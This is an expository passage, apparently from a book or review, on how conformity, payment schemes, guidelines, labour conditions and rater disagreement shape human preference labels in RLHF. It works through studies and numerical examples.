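The vote experiment cannot show whether influence made ratings worse, because nobody can say what score a comment deserved. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) used questions with known answers, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006 (198). The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student estimated every answer five times, alone in a cubicle. Between rounds, students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They were paid only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to agree.

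Seeing others' estimates made the students' own estimates much more similar, but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. A developer who took their close agreement as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

The paper's title suggests that influence does harm, but individual students must have become more accurate on average. This follows from an identity that the paper itself uses:

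average individual error = error of the group's average + spread

The group's error, the spread and the average individual error are all measured as squared distances. Suppose an answer deserves a score of 60 and three raters give it 40, 50 and 60. Their average is 50, so the group's error is 100. The spread is about 67, and the average individual error is about 167. If each rater then moves halfway towards the average, the scores become 45, 50 and 55. The group's error is still 100, but the spread falls to about 17 and the average individual error to about 117. Influence therefore helps a developer who collects one label per item, but not one who averages many. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an experiment in which people's median error in judging proportions fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they first saw others' answers, and then to 9.8.

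Later work also disputes the result for groups. Becker and Brackbill report that influence reliably improves a crowd's judgment when no member has much more influence than the rest. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-examined four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that neither finding holds in general. When a few first guesses were extremely high, groups did better if some members had extra influence, because this stopped those guesses from dominating the average. When the first guesses were more evenly spread, equal influence worked better.

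These experiments all used numerical questions with a true answer. When raters choose the more tactful of two replies, nobody can calculate the group's error, and a developer sees only that the labels agree.

### When it makes sense to follow others

A person who wants to be right should often follow other people. Suppose raters label an item A or B, one after another, and can see all earlier labels. Each would be right 60% of the time working alone, and follows their own judgment when the evidence is tied. If the first two raters choose B, a third who privately leans towards A has two pieces of evidence for B and one for A, and should choose B. Every later rater should also choose B. Economists call this an informational cascade.

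When the first two raters agree, the third is sensible to copy them, but the third label then adds no information. Each rater working alone is right 60% of the time, so the first two are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. If they disagree, the process starts again with the next two. The raters therefore end up copying a wrong label in 0.16/0.52, or 31%, of cases. With 101 raters, the majority is right about 69% of the time, compared with 98% if they had worked independently. Most raters still do better than they would have alone, so they have no reason to stop copying.

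Other people's answers are also much better evidence about whether a drug dose is safe than about which of two poems a rater likes. If the rater follows them in choosing a poem, the rating no longer records the preference that the developer wanted to learn. Even on factual questions, raters need to use the evidence well. *A Survey on the Role of Crowds in Combating Online Misinformation* (2023) notes that evidence from peers can help or mislead people who label false claims.

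### How conformity reaches raters who work alone

Raters who cannot see each other's labels may still learn which answers others expect.

- **Agreement checks.** A project may pay a bonus for matching the majority, or reject the work of raters who often differ from it.
- **Test questions.** Developers mix in items with answers fixed in advance and remove raters who miss too many. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, point out that researchers have mostly studied such checks on objective tasks, where a mismatch is plausibly an error. On a subjective item, it may be a different opinion.
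- **Calibration meetings.** Raters discuss difficult items until they agree how to score them. They have to defend their answers in front of colleagues, as Asch's students did.
- **Adjudication.** A senior rater settles disagreements. Someone whose labels the senior rater keeps overruling may start to predict that person's verdict.

Some of this conformity is legitimate training. A rater who misread the guidelines should change their answers, and sometimes the expected answer is correct because the rules of the job define it that way. But because the raters have learned the same expectations, the developer can no longer treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

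Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju had online workers mark statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. Labels became more consistent when workers had to answer as they thought most other workers would. This can be a good way to stop strong partisans from distorting a factual label. In RLHF, however, it would change what the label measures, since a reward model trained on such answers would learn what raters believe to be popular.

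*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) cites a 2018 study by Carsten Eickhoff, which tested the bandwagon effect and other biases on crowd workers and found that poor task design reduces accuracy. It also mentions workers who share their answers with each other. None of these experiments paid people for agreement while they compared AI answers, so the size of the effect in RLHF is unknown.

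### What pay for agreement rewards

Suppose a rater prefers A but expects 70% of the others to choose B, and earns a 10-cent bonus for matching one randomly chosen colleague. Reporting A earns 3 cents on average, and reporting B earns 7. If the bonus instead depends on matching the majority of five colleagues, the majority chooses B about 84% of the time, so the expected bonus is 1.6 cents for A and 8.4 for B.

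Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer B and 40 prefer A. Honest labels would give a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.4 in favour of B. If 35 of A's supporters report B to earn the bonus, the gap rises to 2.9, and a narrow majority looks nearly unanimous. Raters may also be wrong about what the others prefer. If 60 prefer A but all 100 believe that B is the popular choice, the labels can favour B. Publishing the results would then appear to confirm the mistaken belief.

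### Paying for honesty without an answer key

Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules to avoid this problem. In peer prediction, a rater's pay depends on other raters' reports, but in a way that makes honesty the best strategy if the others are honest too. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents such a rule for comparisons, the kind of label that RLHF uses.

Suppose a rater compares A with B. The software picks a third answer, C, and finds one colleague who compared C with B and another who compared C with A. The rule is

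pay = report × (first colleague's choice − second colleague's choice)

A rater compares answers A and B, while one colleague compares C with B and another compares C with A. The rater's report counts as +1 for A and −1 for B, and each colleague's choice counts as +1 if they picked C and −1 if they didn't. The rater's pay is the report multiplied by the first colleague's choice minus the second's. A rater who finds A better than B should expect C to be picked more often against B than against A. If the rater puts C's chances at 60% against B and 40% against A, the first colleague's choice averages +0.2 and the second's −0.2, so reporting A earns 0.4 on average and reporting B loses 0.4. If everybody ignores the content and picks the answer listed first, with C listed first for both colleagues, the colleagues' choices cancel out and the pay is zero, whereas a plain agreement bonus would reward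 this uniformity.

It does not help a rater who prefers A but knows that most people like B, and who therefore expects C to do better against A than against B. With the chances reversed to 40% and 60%, reporting A loses 0.4 and reporting B earns 0.4. The proof of honesty excludes this case by assuming that raters are alike and that no answer is a favourite before anyone reads it, so that a rater's own impression is the best available guide to everyone else's. Chen, Feng and Yu consider this reasonable for the quality of language model outputs, but say it can fail on polarised subjects such as politics.

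They tested the rule on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people, whom they had selected for relatively similar tastes. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. But nobody received these payments. Random answers are also the wrong comparison for studying conformity, because under the payment formula, someone who knew the popular order would earn the most by reporting it, whatever they liked themselves.

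Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, show that even paying raters simply for agreeing with each other can reward honesty under similar assumptions. They give the example of a reviewer who expects colleagues to mark nearly every paper "acceptable" and so approves a weak one. If reviewers rank papers instead, they have no default answer. The researchers prove that honest ranking then pays best, as long as each of a rater's honest comparisons is more likely to match a colleague's than not. This condition can hold even if some raters are more careful than others. It would fail if raters knew that their colleagues favour long answers, because the longer answer would then be the default.

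### Bayesian truth serum

An older rule deals better with people who know they are in the minority. Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Raters give their own answer and also predict what share of the others will choose each option. The main part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = log(actual share / average predicted share)

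The average here is a geometric one. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

The rater described earlier prefers A and expects 30% of raters to choose it. Those who prefer B might expect only 20% to choose A, because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. If the actual share is 30% and everyone is honest, the scores are as follows.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
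|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 23% | +0.28 |
| B | 70% | 77% | −0.09 |

The rater now does better by reporting A, although B is far more popular. If everyone knew the exact split, the predicted and actual shares would match and both answers would score zero. The rule would then give raters no reason either to be honest or to conform.

The calculation depends on raters sharing the same background beliefs and updating them rationally, and on having enough raters to estimate the shares. Raters also have to trust that honest answers will earn them more, which is hard if they will not work through the logarithms. *Carrot and Stick* criticises the truth serum for requiring complicated reports, since raters must add a forecast to every label. A developer could more easily drop the agreement bonus and pay a flat rate, but that would give raters no financial reason to read carefully.

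Researchers have also applied peer prediction to AI systems. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a language model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. The idea is that honest, informative answers are better predictors of other models' answers.

Raters who share a mistake can still predict one another's answers well. If they all sincerely find a padded answer more helpful, each can expect the others to agree and will be paid for saying so under any of these rules. Peer prediction can remove a reason to misreport a judgment, but it cannot correct a bias that all the raters share.

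## Rating as paid work governed by rules

A rater can give an answer they dislike because a rule requires it, without copying anyone. A football referee does the same when disallowing a goal for offside, even if they enjoyed the goal, and without asking what the crowd would have decided. Paid rating is often a social practice of this kind, a shared way of doing a job in which rules determine the correct answer. A reward model trained on the resulting labels learns those rules, at least in part, as well as any preferences of the raters' own.

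### Following a rule and following colleagues

Some guidelines explicitly require raters to set aside part of their own judgment. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on AI systems that handle images as well as text, raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 by how well a response solves the user's problem, and must ignore safety and moral responsibility. The rule makes sense if developers want to measure helpfulness and safety separately.

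Suppose a user asks how to open the lock on a neighbour's shed, and a rater has to pick the most helpful of three answers under this rule.

| Answer | Who or what favours it |
|---|---|
| A polite refusal | The rater's own taste |
| A general explanation of locks, with a warning | Most of the other raters |
| Complete instructions | The guideline |

A rater who follows the guideline picks the complete instructions even after learning that most colleagues chose the explanation, while a rater who conforms switches to the explanation. If the developer rewrites the guideline so that safety counts, the first rater changes their answer at once, the second waits to see what colleagues choose, and a rater acting out of habit keeps applying the old rule. An experiment could separate these influences by changing the guideline and the colleagues' answers independently, but ordinary labels can't, because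 the guideline and the majority usually favour the same answer.

### Who settles a disputed label

Fieldwork at labelling companies shows how such rules operate. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two firms that label images for other businesses. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 data workers, mainly from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. The researchers observed projects in 2019 and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers elsewhere and staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images.

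Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, said that when she could not settle a label, she asked the team leader, who could ask a quality analyst, who could ask the client. The client had the final say. On one project she was certain of her interpretation until the client corrected her, and she concluded that she "had been wrong all along". Workers at both firms took questions up this chain more often than they settled them among themselves. Managers and workers defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects.

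In Sofia, one client wanted faces sorted by sex, age and seven ethnic categories. The visiting researcher doubted that anyone could tell from a photograph whether a person was over 65. Ali, who managed the project, found the work easy because the client's email listed the categories, and said nobody had asked him about it. Miceli and colleagues interpret this ease as a sign that workers had come to see the client's categories as natural. But the workers may have shared those categories all along, and it is hard to tell from interviews which explanation is right. Asking workers to describe the faces in their own words before they saw the list would have helped to separate the two.

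Another client, in Buenos Aires, supplied no categories. The team had to count the vehicles entering a petrol station and invent its own classes, and some members worried about whether an SUV was a car and what the client had in mind. Nati, a quality analyst, said that they "try to guess what the client would value the most". Guessing the expected answer is a form of conformity, so the distinction is harder to draw when a job has no written rule and the client's verdict is the only standard.

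The researchers chose firms with clear hierarchies to trace decisions to particular people, so these firms are weak evidence of how common such hierarchies are. The workers labelled images rather than comparing AI answers.

### What it costs to depart from the rules

In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada extended this research to three online platforms operating in Venezuela. They analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 people, 41 of them data workers. Their study is not fully independent of the earlier one, because it repeats some of the interview material and appears to include the same Argentine firm.

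Gonzalo, a platform worker, labelled hate speech in social media posts. He said that the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino reader would see it differently, and that the client would mark his work wrong if he disagreed. He therefore knew that the answer the job required differed from his own judgment.

Workers had strong reasons to give the client's answer. Some instructions warned that low-quality responses would lead to a ban without pay. The Venezuelan workers earned an average of about $20 a week from the platforms, and said the national minimum wage was about $1 a month. One of them, Olivia, depended on this income to pay for insulin. Some workers also had to view sexual or violent material, which might affect ratings. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), a larger comparison of three countries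 that builds on this fieldwork, notes that weak national protections leave foreign platforms free to set and enforce rules.

Besides using test questions and agreement checks, the platforms' software showed workers the same item again later and treated a changed answer as spam. This makes it harder to detect non-attitudes by repeating questions. A rater who could lose pay for changing an answer has a reason to remember the first one, or to follow a simple rule that always gives the same result. Consistent answers on such a platform are therefore weaker evidence of a stable preference than they would be from an unpaid volunteer.

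Time limits and changing guidelines also affected the work. Miceli and Posada found that even tasks that required workers' judgment were timed and rewarded quick answers. In one project on road scenes, the instructions at first classed people sitting on the ground as "pedestrian", and an update changed this to "pedestrian lying down". If a developer pools labels from before and after such an update, careful raters will seem to contradict each other, and even themselves, although they all followed the instructions they had.

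Clients and statisticians also mean different things by "noise". Dean, an engineer at a German computer vision company, defined it as "what doesn't fit your guidelines". In the Bradley-Terry model, noise is whatever makes a rater's choice differ from the rater's own utility. If Gonzalo had marked the sentence about Latinos as hateful, Dean would have counted the label as noise, even though it accurately reflected Gonzalo's own view.

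### Examples in the instructions

Guidelines usually contain examples as well as rules, and workers may copy features of the examples that the client never meant to require. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for this copying in 14 datasets of questions that paid workers had written for testing language models. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples, such as "how long" in questions about time. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and 61% of the questions that workers wrote.

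These averages don't prove that workers copied the examples, because some patterns are common in English. In one dataset, questions opening with phrases like "what is" or "what did" made up 14% of the examples but about 40% of the workers' questions. Better evidence comes from an experiment in the paper's appendix, in which graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, either with or without examples.

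| Task and pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of events: "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Identifying who or what a text refers to: "what is the name" | 32% | 8% |

Only ten people took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large. Parmar and colleagues also trained language models on the full datasets. On test questions without the pattern, smaller models scored about 7% lower and larger ones about 3% lower. A test built with the same instructions as the training data can therefore make a model look better than it is. The same could happen to a reward model if developers test it on labels collected under the same guideline as its training data.

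People have more room to imitate examples when writing a question than when choosing between two answers, so examples may affect ratings less. A developer could measure the effect by giving two groups of raters the same written rule with different examples. For example, the good answers could be long in one group's examples and short in the other's. If the first group then favours longer answers on new items, the examples have introduced a shared bias that the rule did not call for.

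### What the rules leave open

No guideline settles every case. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the term "alignment discretion" for the freedom that raters have in deciding which output is better. Given a list of principles and two answers, they distinguish three situations:

- **Consensus.** At least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, so the rater has nothing to decide.
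- **Conflict.** The principles favour different answers. "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful reply in one of their examples, while "See a doctor" better fits a principle of referring people to experts.
- **Indifference.** No principle favours either answer, so the rater's choice rests on something outside the list.

Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset on safety. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. When the principles agreed, human raters chose the other answer in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers call the labels in these cases arbitrary.

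That description is too strong, because the raters were never given these principles or asked to apply them. The researchers took the list from a separate project and applied it after the rating was done. Anthropic had largely let the HH-RLHF workers use their own intuitions about what was harmful, so such labels cannot have come from misreading or ignoring the text of the principles, as *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests.

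Some of the disagreement may also be with GPT-4o rather than with the principles. Two other AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, contradicted the same consensus in 9.3% and 15.6% of the HH-RLHF cases. GPT-4o did so in under 1%, which is expected because it was judged by its own standard. The PKU dataset also has separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The safety labels contradicted the consensus in 14% of cases and the helpfulness labels in 20%. A rater judging only helpfulness has no reason to apply a principle about cruelty, so some of that 20% may be correct answers to the question asked.

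The estimate of how often principles conflict also relies on GPT-4o, but it doesn't depend on what raters knew. If the estimate is roughly right, a rater who memorised all 21 principles would still have to use their own judgment on at least 15% of pairs. Habit, anchoring and conformity can influence the labels on those pairs without the rater breaking any rule.

### Three roles for a rater

Whether raters should follow the developers' rules depends on why the developers want the ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to decide, and the developers can then overrule them freely. Raters may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks, which the developers should take into account even when they disagree. Or raters may have authority as representatives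 of the public, so that their decision counts whether or not it is correct.

Each role calls for different raters and different checks. The table splits evidence in two, because facts and community views need different treatment.

| Role | Suitable raters | Suitable check | Example of a suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to decide as the designers would | The designers' own answers, or agreement between raters | Choosing an excited or a neutral tone |
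| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Agreement between raters | Judging whether a medication dose is correct |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither of these checks | Judging whether quoting offensive song lyrics is acceptable |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Neither of these checks | Deciding whether an AI should take a stance on a disputed election |

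Coyne finds that developers mix these roles. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, so those raters were extending the designers' judgment. But the researchers asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard to use, so one rater might have applied company policy and another their own conscience. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd", which fits the role of evidence. But they also discussed hard cases with raters in a shared channel, which made the raters' judgments less independent.

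The third role is the hardest to reconcile with paid work. Coyne thinks that raters could have authority if they were a representative group and the designers agreed to be bound by their decisions. One objection is that raters answer to the designers who hired them, but Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then keep their distance. That is sound in principle, but the platforms in the Venezuelan fieldwork did not keep their distance. An agency is not independent if its members lose their income whenever they displease the government.

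### A survey, content moderation or the norms of a role

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF resembles both a survey, because developers collect, filter and combine people's judgments, and content moderation, because the result helps determine what a system may produce. They find that it falls short of established survey standards, including those for defining the population and for checking that a question measures the intended concept. They add that it builds its moderation rules so deeply into the system that outsiders struggle to examine them. Their evidence comes from OpenAI's public documents since 2017, which cover only what the company disclosed.

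Polling and content moderation require opposite approaches to instructions. A pollster who told people what makes a good president before asking them to rate one would bias the results, but a moderation team needs a definition of a threat because its decisions would otherwise be inconsistent. Developers who instruct raters closely and then describe the labels as human preferences are trying to get the consistency of moderation while still claiming to measure people's own opinions.

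They could instead stop claiming to measure preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning AI systems with normative standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant. People already judge many jobs this way. A good pharmacist refuses some requests, and customers can accept this as part of the job even when they wanted the drug. On this view, a rater who applies a standard they would not have chosen may be doing what alignment requires. But the proposal also calls for the people affected to negotiate and agree on the standards. In the fieldwork, clients usually wrote the rules alone, and most platform workers had no way to question them.

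### Whether rule-following makes labels invalid

Labels can be valid even when raters follow rules. Suppose 100 raters compare a chatty answer with a neutral one. Seventy personally prefer the chatty answer, but the guideline asks for a neutral tone, so 90 choose the neutral one. With β at 1, the Bradley-Terry gap is about 2.2 in favour of the neutral answer. If everyone had reported their own taste, it would have been about 0.85 in favour of the chatty one.

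The first set of labels is better for a company that wants a neutral assistant. The company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks, and the raters have carried out its decision. But if the company then announces that people prefer neutral answers, it is using those labels to support a false claim. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution. It can also shift responsibility, because the company seems to defer to independent raters after telling them what to choose.

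The hate-speech task is harder to judge, because what counts as hateful is not just a matter of company style. Labels like Gonzalo's may accurately match the client's definition but be poor evidence of what Latinos find hateful. A filter trained on them could allow "kick the latinos out" and still score well in testing if the test labels came from the same guideline.

Workers can also misapply the client's rules. Most of the workers Miceli and Posada interviewed knew little English, and many relied on Google Translate to read their instructions. Yolima, who labelled household images, said that most of her mistakes involved parts of the bathroom, because the client's names for them didn't match hers. Some workers wrote Spanish guides that helped others understand the task, but a mistake in a popular guide could mislead everyone who used it. A developer can catch some of these errors by testing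 raters on cases where the correct label is clear from the guideline, but in other cases such a test can't show whether the rater made a considered judgment or guessed what the client wanted.

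## What disagreement between raters shows

Developers often discover that a rater has misread a guideline, accepted a wrong suggested label or followed a private habit only when two raters label the same item differently. They have usually treated disagreement as error and kept the majority's label. Many researchers now argue that disagreement often reflects legitimate differences of opinion, which a majority vote erases. A dataset can contain both errors and legitimate differences, but few datasets include enough information to show how much of each they contain.

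### Where disagreement comes from

Suppose a parent asks an AI system about a child's fever. One reply says to call a doctor, and the other explains how to judge the fever at home. Two raters pick different replies, which could happen for at least five reasons:

- One rater slipped, by clicking the wrong button or overlooking a mistake in the second reply.
- The item is ambiguous. The parent didn't give the child's age, so one rater imagined a baby and the other a teenager.
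- The raters read the question differently. One took "better" to mean safer and the other took it to mean more informative.
- They have lasting differences of value. One thinks AI systems should leave medical decisions to doctors, and the other thinks parents should decide for themselves.
- One rater's answer is unstable and might be the opposite next week.

The pair of labels looks the same in all five cases, but only a difference in values raises the question of whose view the AI system should follow.

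### Agreement coefficients

Researchers usually summarise disagreement with a coefficient that allows for chance. One of the most common is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is the amount we would see if we shuffled all the labels among the items. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than shuffled labels would. Cohen's kappa is a similar measure for two raters, and its weighted version counts large gaps between scores more heavily than small ones.

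Suppose two raters mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe and agree on 80 of them. If each rater uses the two labels equally often, they would disagree by chance on about 50% of answers, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.60. If each marks 80 answers as safe, they would disagree by chance on only 32%, and alpha falls to about 0.38. The raters agree equally often in both cases, so alphas from datasets with different mixes of items are hard to compare.

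A high alpha also doesn't show that the labels are valid, because anything that pushes raters toward the same labels will raise it. Raters who all followed the rule "pick the longer answer" would reach an alpha of 1 without reading the answers. Showing raters suggested labels has a similar effect, as Schroeder and colleagues found with GPT-4. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, points out that agreement can rise because raters stop differing over trivial details, such as exactly when an event begins, or because they stop expressing meaningful differences.

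Researchers can also raise agreement by removing disagreements from the data. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had students compare pairs of AI answers. Leaving out the pairs with the largest disagreements raised the weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as support for the quality of the data, but the same step would improve agreement in almost any dataset. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) dropped one of its six raters, whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the others. That rater may have been careless or had unusual taste.

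Raters who are given the same rule can still disagree. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes an experiment in which raters saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct and partly aligned their opinions with it. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was still only 0.29.

### Splitting the variation into four parts

Instead of a single coefficient, researchers can estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method that psychologists have long used for tests and surveys. In a simplified form, it treats each score as a sum:

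score = overall average + item + rater + item-by-rater + occasion

Suppose the total variance of the scores is 100 points, divided as follows.

| Component | Variance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 40 | Some answers score higher than others with raters in general |
| Rater | 10 | Some raters are stricter than others about everything |
| Item-by-rater | 20 | A rater consistently likes certain answers more than other raters do |
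| Occasion | 30 | The same rater scores the same answer differently on another day |

If each rater scores each item once, the researchers can estimate the first two components but can't separate the last two. Only 20 of the combined 50 points are lasting differences of opinion about particular items, but all 50 look like such differences.

A second round of ratings separates raters' lasting differences about items from variation between occasions. Two raters' scores for an item share only the item component, so they correlate at 0.40. The same rater's scores for an item on two occasions share everything except the occasion component, so they correlate at 0.70. Subtracting 0.40 for the item and 0.10 for the rater's general strictness from 0.70 leaves 0.20 for lasting differences about items.

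RLHF mostly uses comparisons, in which a rater's strictness cancels out because it affects both answers equally. With the same numbers, 44% of the variance in the difference between one rater's scores for two answers would come from the items, 22% from the item-by-rater interaction and 33% from the occasion. The last two sources, merged, would still account for the remaining 56%, and less than half of that would be lasting.

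Each component can have several causes, so its name is not enough to identify them. If every rater favours long answers, that shared bias goes into the item component, where it looks like quality. One rater's private habit goes into the item-by-rater component, along with differences in raters' values. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) notes that, for repeated ratings by language models, the last component combines variation between runs with whatever else the analysis does not explain.

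Emotion labels show why it helps to separate a rater's general habits from their reactions to particular items. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between how readily a rater applies several labels at once and which neighbouring emotions the rater tends to merge. One rater in its data assigned a core emotion to only 184 of 1,677 items, and so would disagree with almost anyone, whatever the text said. But *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that differences between labels may come more from individual reactions to certain items than from raters' characteristics or the items alone.

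### How often raters disagree with themselves

Few researchers have the same raters label the same items twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported within-rater consistency. They then had 16 online workers label 50 items for each of four tasks and label them again two weeks later.

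Their results allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement is lasting. Two raters can disagree because their own judgments are inconsistent or because they have consistently different views. Only inconsistency can make one rater label the same item differently the second time, so the difference between the two rates estimates the lasting part. Across all tasks, two raters disagreed 33.3% of the time and a single rater disagreed with their own earlier label 25.8% of the time. The difference of 7.5 points is about 23% of the disagreement between raters.

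| Task | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with own earlier label | Lasting share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |

The estimate assumes that raters did not remember their first answers. If they did, even less of the disagreement was lasting. But the estimate also counts raters as unstable if they thought the matter over and changed their minds. The sample was small. The researchers had also chosen items on which earlier raters disagreed, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary items.

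A question about logic and language has the largest share of disagreement that lasts, while offensiveness, which people usually regard as more subjective, has one of the smaller shares. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected the social tasks to be more subjective but found no support for this.

They had also proposed interpreting the two measures together. If raters are consistent with themselves but not with each other, an item is probably subjective. If they are inconsistent in both ways, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters' work is poor. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications were not clearly related to the measurements (p = 0.26). The two researchers also disagreed with each other (kappas between 0.02 and 0.47), so the test may have failed because experts cannot recognise these categories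 by reading an item.

There is less evidence on comparisons of AI answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called an answer "slightly better", their second judgments were so inconsistent with the first that the researchers used only the "much better" judgments to test their models. Weak preferences may therefore account for much of the instability in RLHF data.

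### The same answers in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev asked whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the raters or the task. They took 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data and recruited 33 graduate students. Each student scored 80 answers individually, on a scale from 1 to 5, and at another time compared the same answers in 40 pairs. Two students judged each pair.

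Neither format produced clearly better agreement (0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for comparisons). But raters disagreed strongly on mostly different items in each format, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

How often the students agreed with themselves casts doubt on this explanation. When the researchers converted the separate scores into preferences, a student chose the same option in both formats (the first answer, the second or neither) 60% of the time. Two different students chose the same option 59% of the time when both were comparing pairs. The gap is somewhat larger when measured by kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement (0.50 for self-agreement against 0.40), but individual students' choices still varied a great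 deal between formats.

Some of this variation may have nothing to do with the format, since the students did each one only once and might have answered differently on another day anyway. Abercrombie's raters changed about a quarter of their labels when they repeated the same task. Having the students repeat one format would show how much their answers vary without a change of format, and only the additional variation in the other format would count as an effect of the format.

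### Raters' beliefs and judgments of harm

If disagreement came only from slips and wavering, it would not follow what raters believe. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts, and then gave them questionnaires about their attitudes. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. For these posts, ratings of racism had the following correlations with raters' attitudes and politics:

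| Rater's attitude or politics | Correlation with ratings of racism |
|---|---|
| Agrees with racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Thinks hate speech does harm | +0.53 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Politically conservative | −0.44 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that racist beliefs account statistically for about a third of the variation in raters' average scores on these posts. Averaging over five posts removes some of the inconsistency in each rater's scores, so the correlation with any single label would be weaker. The raters answered the questionnaires after rating the posts, and some may have adjusted their stated beliefs to fit their ratings. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, and the ratings were again linked to racist beliefs and to concern about hate speech.

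These results are strong evidence of lasting differences between raters, but a developer should not necessarily preserve all of them. One of the posts said, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Raters with more racist beliefs tended to find such posts less racist, and a developer may reasonably decide not to give that view equal weight.

For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), Google researchers had 123 Americans rate the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. After removing 19 raters for poor work, the researchers had 104 ratings of each conversation. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

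*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from these data. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with only 36% of the 25 White raters. Random slips are unlikely to explain such a gap, although the researchers chose the example to illustrate their point. In a larger analysis of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, they found no clear effect of race alone once they held other traits constant, but strong effects of some combinations of race and gender.

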